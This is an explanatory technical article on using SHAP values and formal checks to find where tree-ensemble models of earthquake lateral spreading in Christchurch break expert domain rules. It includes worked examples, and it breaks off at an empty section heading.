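# Using SHAP to find violations of domain rules in a trained model, and where local explanations miss them

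## Shapley values, the plots made from them, and the earthquake case

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, it gives every input feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Analysts use SHAP on models too large to read directly, often to find where a model that predicts well has still learned something that experts know to be false.

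The models discussed here take tables as input, where each row describes one case, such as a patient, a loan applicant or a plot of land. Each column holds one feature of the case, except the label column, which records what happened. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels of the training rows. The trained model is a fixed function $f$ that takes one row of feature values and returns a number. Its test accuracy is the share of rows kept out of training that it classifies correctly.

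A domain rule is a statement about how this function must behave, taken from expert knowledge rather than the training data. In earthquake engineering, for example, if two sites differ only in how hard the ground shook, the model should not give the harder-shaken site the lower risk. Such a rule covers every possible input, including combinations of values that appear in no row of the table.

### The Christchurch data

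Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. It happens because of liquefaction, in which shaking makes loose, water-saturated sand or silt behave like a liquid. The US Geological Survey (USGS) page *Lateral Spread* notes that lateral spreading usually occurs on very gentle slopes or flat terrain. The ground moves toward a free face, an open edge such as a river bank. USGS's *Liquefaction in Subsurface Layer of Sand* describes a case in which a crust of unliquefied sand and silt slid toward the Pajaro River on top of a liquefied layer. This movement breaks buried pipes and damages the foundations of bridges and buildings.

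The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, caused a great deal of it, and the researchers Durante and Rathje compiled a dataset of the affected sites. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, uses 7,291 sites with four features:

| Feature | Range in the data |
|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.37 to 6.05 m |
| Distance to the nearest free face | 0 to 3.29 km |
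| Slope of the ground surface | 0 to 10.92% |
| Peak ground acceleration (the strength of shaking) | 0.33 to 0.57 g |

Engineers expect the risk to fall with deeper groundwater and greater distance from the free face, and to rise with steeper slopes and stronger shaking. All the shaking values come from a single earthquake and span a narrow range, so a model's prediction at 0.2 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity) is an extrapolation.

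A site counts as positive if remote sensing measured a displacement of more than 0.3 m, and 42% of the sites are positive. *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) uses this cut-off because earlier work could not statistically distinguish smaller displacements from no movement. Labels near the cut-off are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a site that moved 0.259 m counts as negative.

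Hsiao and colleagues used 6,505 sites, included elevation as a fifth feature, and measured distance to the river. Their numbers and Kumar's come from different models and are not interchangeable. A companion study, *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), examines the Christchurch earthquake again, using an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM is a sum of one-feature curves and two-feature tables, each of which an engineer can inspect.

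### Tree ensembles and log-odds

Most of the Christchurch models are tree ensembles. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, follows the matching branch to another comparison, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the leaf value that tree $t$ returns for input $x$, $T$ is the number of trees and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Gradient boosting, the technique behind the widely used program XGBoost, adds the trees one after another during training. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) describes each new tree as predicting the errors left by the previous trees.

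Kumar gives a toy ensemble of two trees whose values are added with no constant term. The first tree splits on groundwater depth at 2.5 m and then on shaking at 0.42 g. For shallow groundwater it returns 0.3 under weak shaking and 0.5 under strong shaking; for deep groundwater it returns −0.1 under weak shaking and 0.05 under strong shaking. The second tree returns 0.2 if the free face is nearer than 1 km and −0.3 otherwise. For a site with groundwater at 1.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g, the trees return 0.5 and 0.2, so the output is 0.7.

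That output is in log-odds. If $p$ is the predicted probability of spreading, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, positive values to higher probabilities, and negative values to lower ones. The toy site's 0.7 corresponds to 67%. The effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 raises a prediction of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 93% only to about 97%. SHAP values for such classifiers are normally in log-odds, so a value of +0.5 does not mean an increase of fifty percentage points.

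A person can check the toy model by eye, but not Kumar's main XGBoost model, which has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves.

### Accuracy and the rules

The XGBoost model of Hsiao and colleagues classified 84.21% of its test sites correctly, but at some of the most strongly shaken sites, the shaking lowered the predicted risk. Kumar's model reached 82.5% accuracy and broke all four rules that Kumar checked, on groundwater depth, shaking, distance and flat ground.

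A model can be accurate and still violate a domain rule, because accuracy is an average over the rows in the test set and the rule may apply mainly where there are very few rows. Only 4 training observations fall in the region that Kumar's distance rule covers. A model could misclassify all four and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

Kumar traces the fault with shaking to sparse data as well. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the counts that Hsiao and colleagues report run against the rule. Of their training sites, 17% of those with shaking above 0.52 g had spread, compared with 46% of those between 0.37 and 0.375 g. Some of the strongly shaken sites lay on high ground far from the river, which is a good physical reason for them not to spread. But a model can fit their labels just as well by treating the strong shaking itself as the reason. On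 data like these, breaking the rule can raise accuracy, and testing on rows from the same earthquake will not reveal the violation.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley's problem was how to divide the payoff of a group when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. In SHAP the features take the place of the players. The payoff $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is the output to expect from the model when only the features in $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

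$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty set. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$.

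The fraction weights each set $S$ by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ precede $i$ when the features become known one at a time in random order. There are $|N|!$ possible orders. The features in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features in $(|N|-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) state in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

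In any one order, the steps lead from the output with nothing known to the output with everything known. The average over orders has the same total, and so

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

The term $v(\varnothing)$ is the base value, the model's average output over the background data (the rows from which SHAP draws replacement values for unknown features). The base value and the features' Shapley values add up to the prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley's formula divides a prediction additively while satisfying local accuracy and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, the feature's credit does not go down.

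Consistency compares two models on one input, so it does not guarantee what happens within one model as a feature rises, which is what the rule about shaking concerns. Sundararajan and Najmi caution more generally that the proof of uniqueness takes $v$ as given, but there are several defensible ways to define $v$ for the same model, and they produce different SHAP values.

### A three-factor example by hand

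Hsiao and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model that gives a risk score from 0 to 100. The site is 150 m from the river, with shaking of 0.35 g and groundwater at 1.5 m, and its score is 60. The expected scores for each set of known features are:

| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Distance | 70 |
| Shaking | 5 |
| Groundwater | 20 |
| Distance and groundwater | 45 |
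| Distance and shaking | 50 |
| Shaking and groundwater | 40 |
| All three | 60 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. In the order distance, shaking, groundwater, the score goes from 50 to 70, then to 50, then to 60, so the contributions are +20, −20 and +10. The other five orders work in the same way:

| Order of arrival | Distance | Shaking | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, shaking, groundwater | +20 | −20 | +10 |
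| Distance, groundwater, shaking | +20 | +15 | −25 |
| Shaking, distance, groundwater | +45 | −45 | +10 |
| Shaking, groundwater, distance | +20 | −45 | +35 |
| Groundwater, distance, shaking | +25 | +15 | −30 |
| Groundwater, shaking, distance | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| Sum | +150 | −60 | −30 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +25 | −10 | −5 |

The three values add up to 10, which is the score of 60 minus the base value of 50. The subset formula gives the same result with fewer terms. For distance, it weights the empty set by 1/3, each single feature by 1/6 and the pair by 1/3, which gives 20/3 + 45/6 + 25/6 + 20/3 = 25.

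Shaking's Shapley value of −10 is an average over orders. Shaking lowers the score by 45 when it is added first and raises it by 20 when it is added after groundwater alone. Someone who sees only the −10 cannot tell this model from one in which shaking lowers the score by 10 in every order.

Three features need 8 expected scores, and each further feature doubles the number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a mortality dataset with 79 features, too many for any computer to go through every subset. Its algorithm, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in a manageable time.

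### Treating a feature as unknown

The example took the eight expected scores as given. In practice someone has to compute them, and a trained model needs a number in every column. One older approach retrains the model on each subset of features, but this takes a lot of computation and brings in models other than the one under audit. SHAP keeps the original model and fills in the unknown features with values from background data. To find the expected score when only distance is known, the program holds distance at 150 m, takes shaking and groundwater from a row of the background data, and runs the model. It repeats this for many rows and averages the outputs.

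The variants of SHAP differ in how they choose the replacement values:

- Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data without regard to the features that are kept, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$.
- Conditional SHAP draws them from the distribution that the unknown features have in cases that share the kept values, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

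Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the conditional variant "observational". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions of $v$ agree only when the features are independent. Hsiao and colleagues describe elevation and shaking as strongly correlated in the Christchurch case, so the features there are not independent. The choice of definition matters to an auditor because conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses, while interventional SHAP may run the model on combinations of values that do not occur.

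The name SHAP does not identify which variant produced a given number. Lundberg and Lee defined the method with conditional expectations, then approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which made the method practical. As Lundberg and colleagues released it, TreeExplainer estimated the expectations from the paths through the trees by default and offered the independence assumption as an option. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report such choices along with the results, which seems like the minimum for an audit.

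For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Suppose shaking has a coefficient of 10 per g and an average of 0.43 g. A site at 0.53 g then gets +1.0 for shaking, and a site at 0.33 g gets −1.0. This model obeys the rule that stronger shaking must not lower the risk, yet shaking has a negative SHAP value at every site where it is below average.

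### What the plots show and leave out

A waterfall plot shows a single prediction. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page, the plot starts at the base value at the bottom, and each row moves the running total up (red) or down (blue) until it reaches the model's output. The longest bars are at the top. Hsiao and colleagues show one for a site 6 m from the river. The base value is −0.369 and the prediction is 93.1%, or about 2.60 in log-odds, so the five bars must add up to about 2.97. The bar for the river is the longest, and the bar for shaking, at about +0.06, is the shortest.

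A waterfall plot does not show what the model would return if a feature changed. The same page has an example from a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance, but it takes a plot of many people to see that small capital gains lower the prediction more than having none. A waterfall plot also shows ten rows by default and merges the least influential features into one bar, which could hide the feature that a rule is about, though not when the model has only four or five features.

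The bar chart summarises many predictions. Each bar is the mean absolute SHAP value of one feature, as defined on SHAP's *bar plot* page. In the model of Hsiao and colleagues, shaking has the longest bar, at 0.84, and slope the shortest, at 0.19. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the chart would look the same if every SHAP value for shaking had the opposite sign. An auditor can therefore see roughly how much a feature matters to the model, but not whether it moves predictions in the right direction.

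*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed two plots that keep the individual values. The summary plot, now usually called a beeswarm plot, has one row per feature, with one dot per input. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the value of the feature (red for high, blue for low). Dots pile up where many inputs have similar SHAP values. The plot also shows the direction of a feature's effect, since red dots lie on the left if high values lower the output. But the colour gives only a rough idea of the feature's value, and nothing links a dot in one row to the dots for the same input in the other rows.

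The order of the rows can mislead too. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, features are sorted by mean absolute SHAP value by default, which favours broad effects over rare large ones. Suppose a feature has a SHAP value of −3 at 10 sites out of 1,000 and zero at the rest. Its mean absolute value is 0.03, so it ranks below a feature that contributes 0.1 everywhere. An auditor who suspects a fault in a small part of the data can sort by the maximum absolute value instead.

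The dependence plot shows one feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and a dot for each input. The older partial dependence plot draws the model's average output as a single line. In a dependence plot, dots with the same feature value can lie at different heights, and according to SHAP's *scatter plot* page, this vertical spread comes from interactions with other features. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show which one is involved. In the income model, being 20 years old lowers the model's output more for people with a high level of education than for people with a low one.

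Of the four plots, this one comes closest to showing how the model responds to a feature. But the rule about shaking is about sites that differ only in shaking, and two dots at different levels of shaking represent sites that usually also differ in groundwater, distance and slope.

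## Stating the rule and the evidence that would show it broken

A checkable rule states which inputs it covers, what condition they must meet, and what the output must then be. For example, an engineer may expect the risk of spreading to fall with deeper groundwater, but an auditor cannot check this until the engineer specifies how deep the groundwater must be, what the model may still predict at that depth, and which sites count.

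*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that restricts the outputs. In one example, for models that predict whether offenders will reoffend, the precondition takes a person and a copy of that person with 1 to 10 more felonies, up to a limit of 20. The postcondition requires the copy's predicted risk to be no lower than the original person's.

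Kumar writes the four rules for the Christchurch models in a similar way. An input is $(g, \ell, s, p)$, where $g$ is groundwater depth in metres, $\ell$ the distance to the nearest free face in kilometres, $s$ the slope in percent and $p$ the peak ground acceleration in g. The output $f$ is in log-odds, so the model predicts spreading when $f > 0$. Every rule applies within the same box of inputs, $\mathcal{X}$, which spans each feature's range in the data, except that slopes stop at 10.5%.

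This box contains all but two of the 7,291 sites, and the rules apply only inside it. It also contains combinations of values that no real site has, and whether a violation at such a combination matters is a separate question.

### The four rules

Rule A concerns groundwater:

$$\forall (g,\ell,s,p) \in \mathcal{X}: \quad g > 5 \;\Rightarrow\; f(g,\ell,s,p) \le 0$$

The predicted probability of spreading must not exceed 50% wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m, whatever the values of the other three features. This is because soil must lie below the water table to liquefy, as the regional council Environment Canterbury explains, and deep groundwater leaves a thick layer of dry ground on top. Kumar cites earlier work that found the surface effects of liquefaction to be negligible once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, and sets the threshold at 5 m to be conservative. The rule therefore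 allows the model to predict spreading where groundwater is 4.5 m deep.

Rule B concerns shaking:

$$\forall (g,\ell,s,p),\,(g,\ell,s,p') \in \mathcal{X}: \quad p' \ge p \;\Rightarrow\; f(g,\ell,s,p') \ge f(g,\ell,s,p)$$

If shaking increases at a site and nothing else changes, the model's output must not fall. It may stay the same, as a tree ensemble's output often does when an input changes slightly. Stronger shaking produces more ground movement, and Kumar treats this as a basic consequence of soil dynamics that holds for any values of the other features.

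The formula uses the same $g$, $\ell$ and $s$ on both sides because the rule would be wrong otherwise. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls a model weakly monotone if its output never falls when one feature rises and the others stay fixed, and strongly monotone if this holds even when the other features change arbitrarily. Under strong monotonicity, a site 3 km from the river with deep groundwater and shaking of 0.50 g would have to get at least as high a risk as a wet riverbank at 0.40 g. Engineers don't expect that, so rule B requires only weak monotonicity.

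Rule B also compares log-odds, not predicted classes. If stronger shaking lowers the predicted probability of spreading from 62% to 60%, the model breaks the rule even though it predicts spreading both times.

Rule C concerns distance:

$$\forall (g,\ell,s,p) \in \mathcal{X}: \quad (\ell > 2.5 \,\wedge\, p < 0.35) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g,\ell,s,p) \le 0$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The model must not predict spreading at a site that is more than 2.5 km from a free face and has shaking below 0.35 g. Both thresholds lie outside the range in which spreading was observed in Christchurch. *Assessment of Empirical Lateral Spreading Displacement Models* examined four areas along the Avon River, where the 2011 movement extended from 100 m to more than 600 m inland. The weakest shaking at a site with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g. Four training sites meet the rule's condition, and none of them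 spread.

Rule D adds flat ground to the condition:

$$\forall (g,\ell,s,p) \in \mathcal{X}: \quad (s < 0.1 \,\wedge\, \ell > 2.5 \,\wedge\, p < 0.35) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g,\ell,s,p) \le 0$$

Rule D has a stronger physical case than rule C. *Changes in Vulnerability to Lateral Spreading*, an official study of land damage in the Canterbury earthquakes, describes two settings in which spreading typically occurs: sloping ground, and flat ground close to a free face. Rule D excludes both, but rule C excludes only flat ground close to a free face. Rule C therefore still covers sites on slopes of up to 10.5%, where the ground could move downhill with no river nearby.

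Logically, though, D is the weaker requirement. Every input that meets D's condition also meets C's, so any counterexample to D is also a counterexample to C. However, a prediction of spreading 2.6 km from a free face, on a 2% slope with shaking of 0.34 g, breaks C but not D. Kumar includes D to check whether a model that breaks C does so even where the physical reasons for spreading are weakest.

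Rule A is a threshold rule, which fixes the output wherever one feature passes a given value. Rule B is a monotonicity rule. Rules C and D are compound rules, whose conditions involve several features.

### Thresholds are local choices

Kumar describes the thresholds as bounds for Christchurch that engineers elsewhere should recalibrate. New Zealand's official guidance shows how much they can vary. *Planning and Engineering Guidance for Potentially Liquefaction-Prone Land* (2017) lets planners treat damage from liquefaction as unlikely below a certain level of shaking or beyond a certain depth of groundwater, and both depend on the age of the soil:

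| Soil deposit | Shaking below | Or groundwater deeper than |
|---|---|---|
| Late Holocene (river channels, floodplains, estuaries, fills) | 0.1 g | 8 m |
| Holocene (less than 11,000 years old) | 0.2 g | 6 m |
| Latest Pleistocene (11,000 to 15,000 years old) | 0.3 g | 4 m |

The shaking values are for an earthquake of magnitude 7.5, and planners scale them for other magnitudes. On a young floodplain, rule A forbids predictions at 5 to 8 m that the guidance does not rule out. On the oldest of these soils, it permits predictions at 4 to 5 m that are unlikely under the guidance. The Christchurch models have no column for soil age, so a rule about their inputs cannot distinguish young soils from old ones.

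Moving the threshold to 8 m would not solve the problem. The box $\mathcal{X}$ ends at 6.05 m, so no input would meet the condition and every model would satisfy the rule, however badly it handled groundwater. An auditor should therefore check that some inputs meet a rule's condition before counting a pass in the model's favour.

Whether a rule applies to a site also depends on how its features were measured. Under the guidance, planners should assume a high groundwater level, such as a typical seasonal high. A site with groundwater at 5.2 m in a dry month and 4.7 m in a wet one falls under rule A only if the data table records the dry-month level.

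The guidance says there are "no firm guidelines" on how far spreading can extend. As a starting point, it suggests paying particular attention to susceptible land within 200 m of a free face more than 2 m high, or within 100 m of a lower one. The 2.5 km in rule C is more than ten times as far, so reasonable disagreement about the typical extent of spreading would hardly affect it. Rule B has no threshold, so it is the easiest of the four to apply in another region.

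### What one input can prove

Each rule is a statement about all inputs in the box, so a single exception refutes it. For rule A, an exception is one input with $g > 5$ and $f > 0$. Kumar's two-tree toy model from the previous section has such exceptions. It has only eight possible outputs, one for each combination of branches:

| Groundwater | Shaking | Free face nearer than 1 km | Free face 1 km away or more |
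|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 m | Below 0.42 g | 0.5 | 0 |
| Below 2.5 m | 0.42 g or more | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 m or more | Below 0.42 g | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 m or more | 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first column, "below 2.5 m" means a depth of less than 2.5 m. For a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g, the first tree returns 0.05 and the second 0.2, so the output is 0.25, a probability of 56%. The model predicts spreading even though the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, so this prediction breaks rule A.

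The auditor needs no other information to reach this verdict, including whether the site spread. SHAP values divide the output among the features but don't change the output or the groundwater depth. An auditor with a table of predictions can therefore find such violations without computing SHAP values, by filtering for rows with groundwater deeper than 5 m and positive log-odds.

Compound rules are checked the same way, but with more conditions to check before looking at the output. In the toy model, sites beyond 2.5 km with shaking below 0.35 g get either 0 or −0.4. Neither is above zero, so the model satisfies C and therefore D.

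### Why a monotonicity rule needs two

Suppose someone changes one leaf of the toy model so that the first tree returns 0.2 instead of 0.5 for shallow groundwater and strong shaking. A site with groundwater at 1.5 m and a free face 0.5 km away now gets 0.5 at 0.40 g and 0.4 at 0.45 g, or 62% and 60%. Each prediction looks reasonable on its own for wet ground near a river, so you have to compare the two to see that the model breaks rule B.

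No single prediction could have shown that the model violates rule B. A model that returned 0.4 for every input would obey the rule, so an output of 0.4 at one site is consistent with it, and the same is true of any other value. Even a whole test set can't show a violation if no two sites share the same groundwater depth, distance and slope, because some function matches all the outputs and never falls with shaking. To test rule B, the auditor has to copy a site, change only its shaking and run the model again.

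Christakis and colleagues draw the same distinction with a bank's lending model. Checking that the model denies a loan to a person with no income takes one run, but checking that a person who was denied a loan would still be denied it with a lower income takes two. They call the second kind of rule a 2-safety property, and a counterexample to it is a pair of runs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes a standard way to look for such a pair, which is to join two copies of the model and treat them as a single program with two inputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that for networks built from ReLU units, a common type, checking monotonicity has the same worst-case complexity as checking that outputs stay within given bounds, even though it requires a second run.

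Sharma and Wehrheim give an example in which the data and the model's accuracy both look faultless. Their table lists the income, number of children, current contract length and loan size of five applicants, and longer contracts never go with smaller loans. A decision tree trained on the table could classify all five correctly and still break the rule. For an applicant with an income of $30,000 and no children, their tree predicts a high loan at a contract length of 9 and a medium loan at 10. No two rows in the table differ only in contract length, as these two cases do.

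### What passing tests can prove

An input that passes shows only that the model obeys the rule at that input. But we can prove that the original toy model obeys rule B everywhere, because the table above lists every output it can give. Raising the shaking past 0.42 g increases the output from 0.5 to 0.7, from 0 to 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.25 or from −0.4 to −0.25, and these are the only changes that shaking can cause.

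Any tree ensemble has finitely many such regions, since each tree compares features with a finite list of thresholds. Passing tests prove a rule if they reach every region where it applies, but not if they miss one. For rule B, they must also compare the regions that a change in shaking can connect. Kumar ran the main XGBoost model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of rule C, but an SMT solver, which checks all the regions at once, found one. For a model whose output varies smoothly, no finite list of passing inputs is enough by itself, because the output could cross the limit between two of them.

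### Matching the tool to the rule

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides a SHAP explanation should state what a reader can and cannot conclude from it. For domain rules, that depends on the kind of rule.

The labels on a waterfall plot give one input's feature values and the model's output, which is all the evidence needed to refute a threshold or compound rule. The bars add no further evidence. Refuting a monotonicity rule requires a second input, which the plot doesn't show, but the bars can sometimes make up for this because computing SHAP values involves running the model on other inputs.

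*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) makes this precise for interventional SHAP. Its decomposition expresses each SHAP value as an average of Shapley values, each computed against a single background row. For shaking, every one of those is itself an average of differences of the form

$$f(p_{\text{site}},\, r) - f(p_{\text{row}},\, r)$$

where $r$ stands for the other features, which are the same in both terms. If the model obeys rule B and the site's shaking is at least as strong as the row's, none of these differences can be negative. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, proves the corresponding result for a single baseline. So if a site has shaking at least as strong as every background row, a negative bar for shaking proves that the model breaks rule B somewhere, though it does not show at which pair of inputs. At most sites some background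 rows have stronger shaking, and a negative bar there proves nothing, as the linear model in the previous section showed.

A dependence plot shows SHAP values, not outputs, so it cannot establish that a prediction is on the wrong side of zero. For rule B, a downward trend is a reason to investigate. A dot below zero proves a violation if its site has shaking at least as strong as every background row, for the same reason as in a waterfall plot. Chen also shows that, for a monotone model and a fixed baseline, a feature's Shapley value cannot fall as the feature rises. Two dots whose inputs differ only in shaking therefore prove a violation if the one with stronger shaking has the lower SHAP value, though real sites seldom form such pairs.

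A sweep creates these pairs deliberately, by varying one feature of a site and recording the output. The site's other features stay fixed, so a sweep of shaking at a site 1 km from the river never meets the condition of rule C, however many levels of shaking it includes.

| Kind of rule | Waterfall plot | Dependence plot | Sweep | Exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (A) | Can prove a violation at the plotted input, through the feature value and output | Can suggest where to look, but does not show the output | Can prove a violation at any point past the threshold; a pass covers only the points tried | Finds a counterexample or proves that none exists in the box |
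| Monotonicity (B) | Normally cannot show a violation; exception: a negative interventional SHAP value where the feature is at least as high as in every background row | Can suggest a violation; proves one in the same exceptional case as a waterfall plot, or if the SHAP value falls between two inputs that differ in that feature alone | Can prove a violation with any two points between which the output falls; a pass covers one setting of the other features | Finds a pair of inputs or proves that none exists in the box |
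| Compound (C, D) | Can prove a violation at the plotted input, if it meets every condition | Can suggest where to look, but does not show the output | Can prove a violation if the fixed features meet their share of the conditions | Finds a counterexample or proves that none exists in the box |

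## Reading a waterfall plot, and why the offending feature can have the smallest bar

Kumar gives a waterfall plot for an input that breaks rule A, under which the model must not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. Groundwater is 5.65 m deep, the nearest free face is 1.21 km away, the slope is 4.86% and the shaking is 0.51 g. Kumar's main XGBoost model returns +2.31 in log-odds, a 91% probability of spreading. Read from the bottom up, the plot goes as follows:

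| Row | Bar | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −0.37 | 41% |
| Groundwater (5.65 m) | −0.12 | −0.49 | 38% |
| Slope (4.86%) | +0.52 | +0.03 | 51% |
| Shaking (0.51 g) | +0.61 | +0.64 | 65% |
| Distance (1.21 km) | +1.67 | +2.31 | 91% |

Subtracting the sum of the four bars, 2.68, from the model's output, 2.31, gives a base value of about −0.37. Hsiao and colleagues report a base value of −0.369 for their own model and explain that it is negative because fewer than half of the sites spread.

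The plot stacks the bars by size, but each bar is an average over all 24 orders in which the four features can be added. The running totals between the base value and the output are therefore not predictions for any site. The total crosses zero at the slope bar, but it would cross at the distance bar if that bar came first. The crossing therefore does not mean that slope determined the sign of the output.

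Kumar expects an engineer to see a site close to a free face, with strong shaking and steep ground, and to find the prediction reasonable. The error is that the groundwater bar is too short. Groundwater this deep should have kept the prediction at or below 50% on its own, but it lowered the log-odds by only 0.12. Checking the bar's sign would not reveal this, because the bar is negative, as it should be when deep groundwater lowers the risk. A reader who starts with the longest bars would not find the error there, because a feature with too little influence has a short bar.

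The plot also doesn't show how long the groundwater bar should be, and readers may not notice the omission. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model, including a chart of SHAP values. The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when they looked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made an assumption instead without realising it.

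### The bar that would have satisfied the rule

An auditor can work out the missing mark. If the base value and the other three bars stay as they are, the groundwater bar has to drop by the whole of the output to bring the total to zero:

$$\phi_{\text{required}} = \phi_{\text{actual}} - f(x) = -0.12 - 2.31 = -2.43$$

The actual bar is about a twentieth of that length.

This comparison can't change whether the rule is violated, because the gap between the two bars always equals the output. It does show whether the feature lowered the output a lot, though not enough, or hardly at all. The gap also varies between violations. In another of Kumar's counterexamples to rule A, groundwater is at 5.001 m and the output is only +0.065, so a groundwater bar lower by 0.065 would have been enough.

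In Kumar's two-tree toy model, the offending feature can also have the longest bar. With groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g, the model returns 0.25 and breaks rule A. The base value is 0.265 if the features are independent in the background data, 80% of the rows have groundwater shallower than 2.5 m, half have shaking of at least 0.42 g, and half are within 1 km of a free face.

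Only the second tree uses distance, so the distance bar is that tree's output of 0.2 minus its average of −0.05, which is +0.25. In the first tree, learning that the groundwater is deep lowers the expected output by 0.34 if shaking is still unknown (from 0.315 to −0.025) and by 0.36 if it is known (from 0.41 to 0.05). The groundwater bar is the average of these two changes, −0.35. The same method gives a shaking bar of +0.085. The groundwater bar is the longest and has the right sign, but the model still breaks the rule because the required bar is −0.60.

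Kumar found something similar in an EBM trained without constraints. At a site 5 m from a free face, with groundwater at the 5 m threshold, the groundwater curve lowers the output, but distance, slope and shaking together outweigh it, and the output is +1.68, or 84%. In both of these models, other features outweigh a substantial groundwater effect, whereas in the waterfall at 5.65 m the groundwater effect is close to zero.

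The required bar of −2.43 assumes that the other bars stay the same. This would be nearly true if someone repaired the model by subtracting 2.31 from its output wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m. This correction depends on groundwater alone, so interventional SHAP gives none of it to the other features. A small part goes to the base value, in proportion to the share of background rows deeper than 5 m. In Hsiao and colleagues' data, only 117 of 6,505 sites have groundwater deeper than 3.70 m. With similar background data, the base value would fall by at most about 0.04, and the groundwater bar would be about −2.4.

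### What the plot gets right

Kumar concludes that SHAP decomposes predictions but does not validate them. That is fair, though the plot did not misreport the model, since Kumar acknowledges that −0.12 is the correct SHAP value. The groundwater depth and output on the plot are enough to show that the model violates rule A. An engineer would miss the violation only by judging whether the bars look plausible without first checking the prediction against the rule. Kumar's example proves that the offending feature can have the smallest bar, but there is no count of how often this happens across many counterexamples.

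The longest bar deserves a question of its own. Kumar's imagined engineer reads it as a sign that the site is close to a free face, but 1.21 km is not close. In the areas studied along the Avon River, the 2011 movement extended only some hundreds of metres inland. The distance bars at individual sites in the model of Hsiao and colleagues also make +1.67 look odd:

| Distance to the river | SHAP value for distance |
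|---|---|
| 99 m | +1.41 |
| 465 m | +0.62 |
| 1 km | +0.52 |
| 2.1 km | −1.6 |

In Kumar's model, a site more than a kilometre from a free face gets a longer positive bar than Hsiao and colleagues found for a site 99 m away. In the EBM from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, the distance curve peaks at 1.61 around 0.1 km and falls to −0.36 by 0.49 km. The researchers take this as evidence that distance works much like a threshold, beyond which a free face no longer matters.

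None of this proves that the +1.67 for distance is a fault. Kumar's model lacks the elevation feature that the other two models have, and the EBM curve leaves out interactions, whereas a SHAP value includes a share of them. The value also violates none of Kumar's four rules, since rules C and D apply only beyond 2.5 km. An engineer who looked at the longest bar and its label could still reasonably have become suspicious of distance rather than groundwater. Correcting distance might not have been enough to satisfy rule A, because with a distance bar of +0.52 and the other bars unchanged, the output would still have been +1.16.

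### Contributions that cancel

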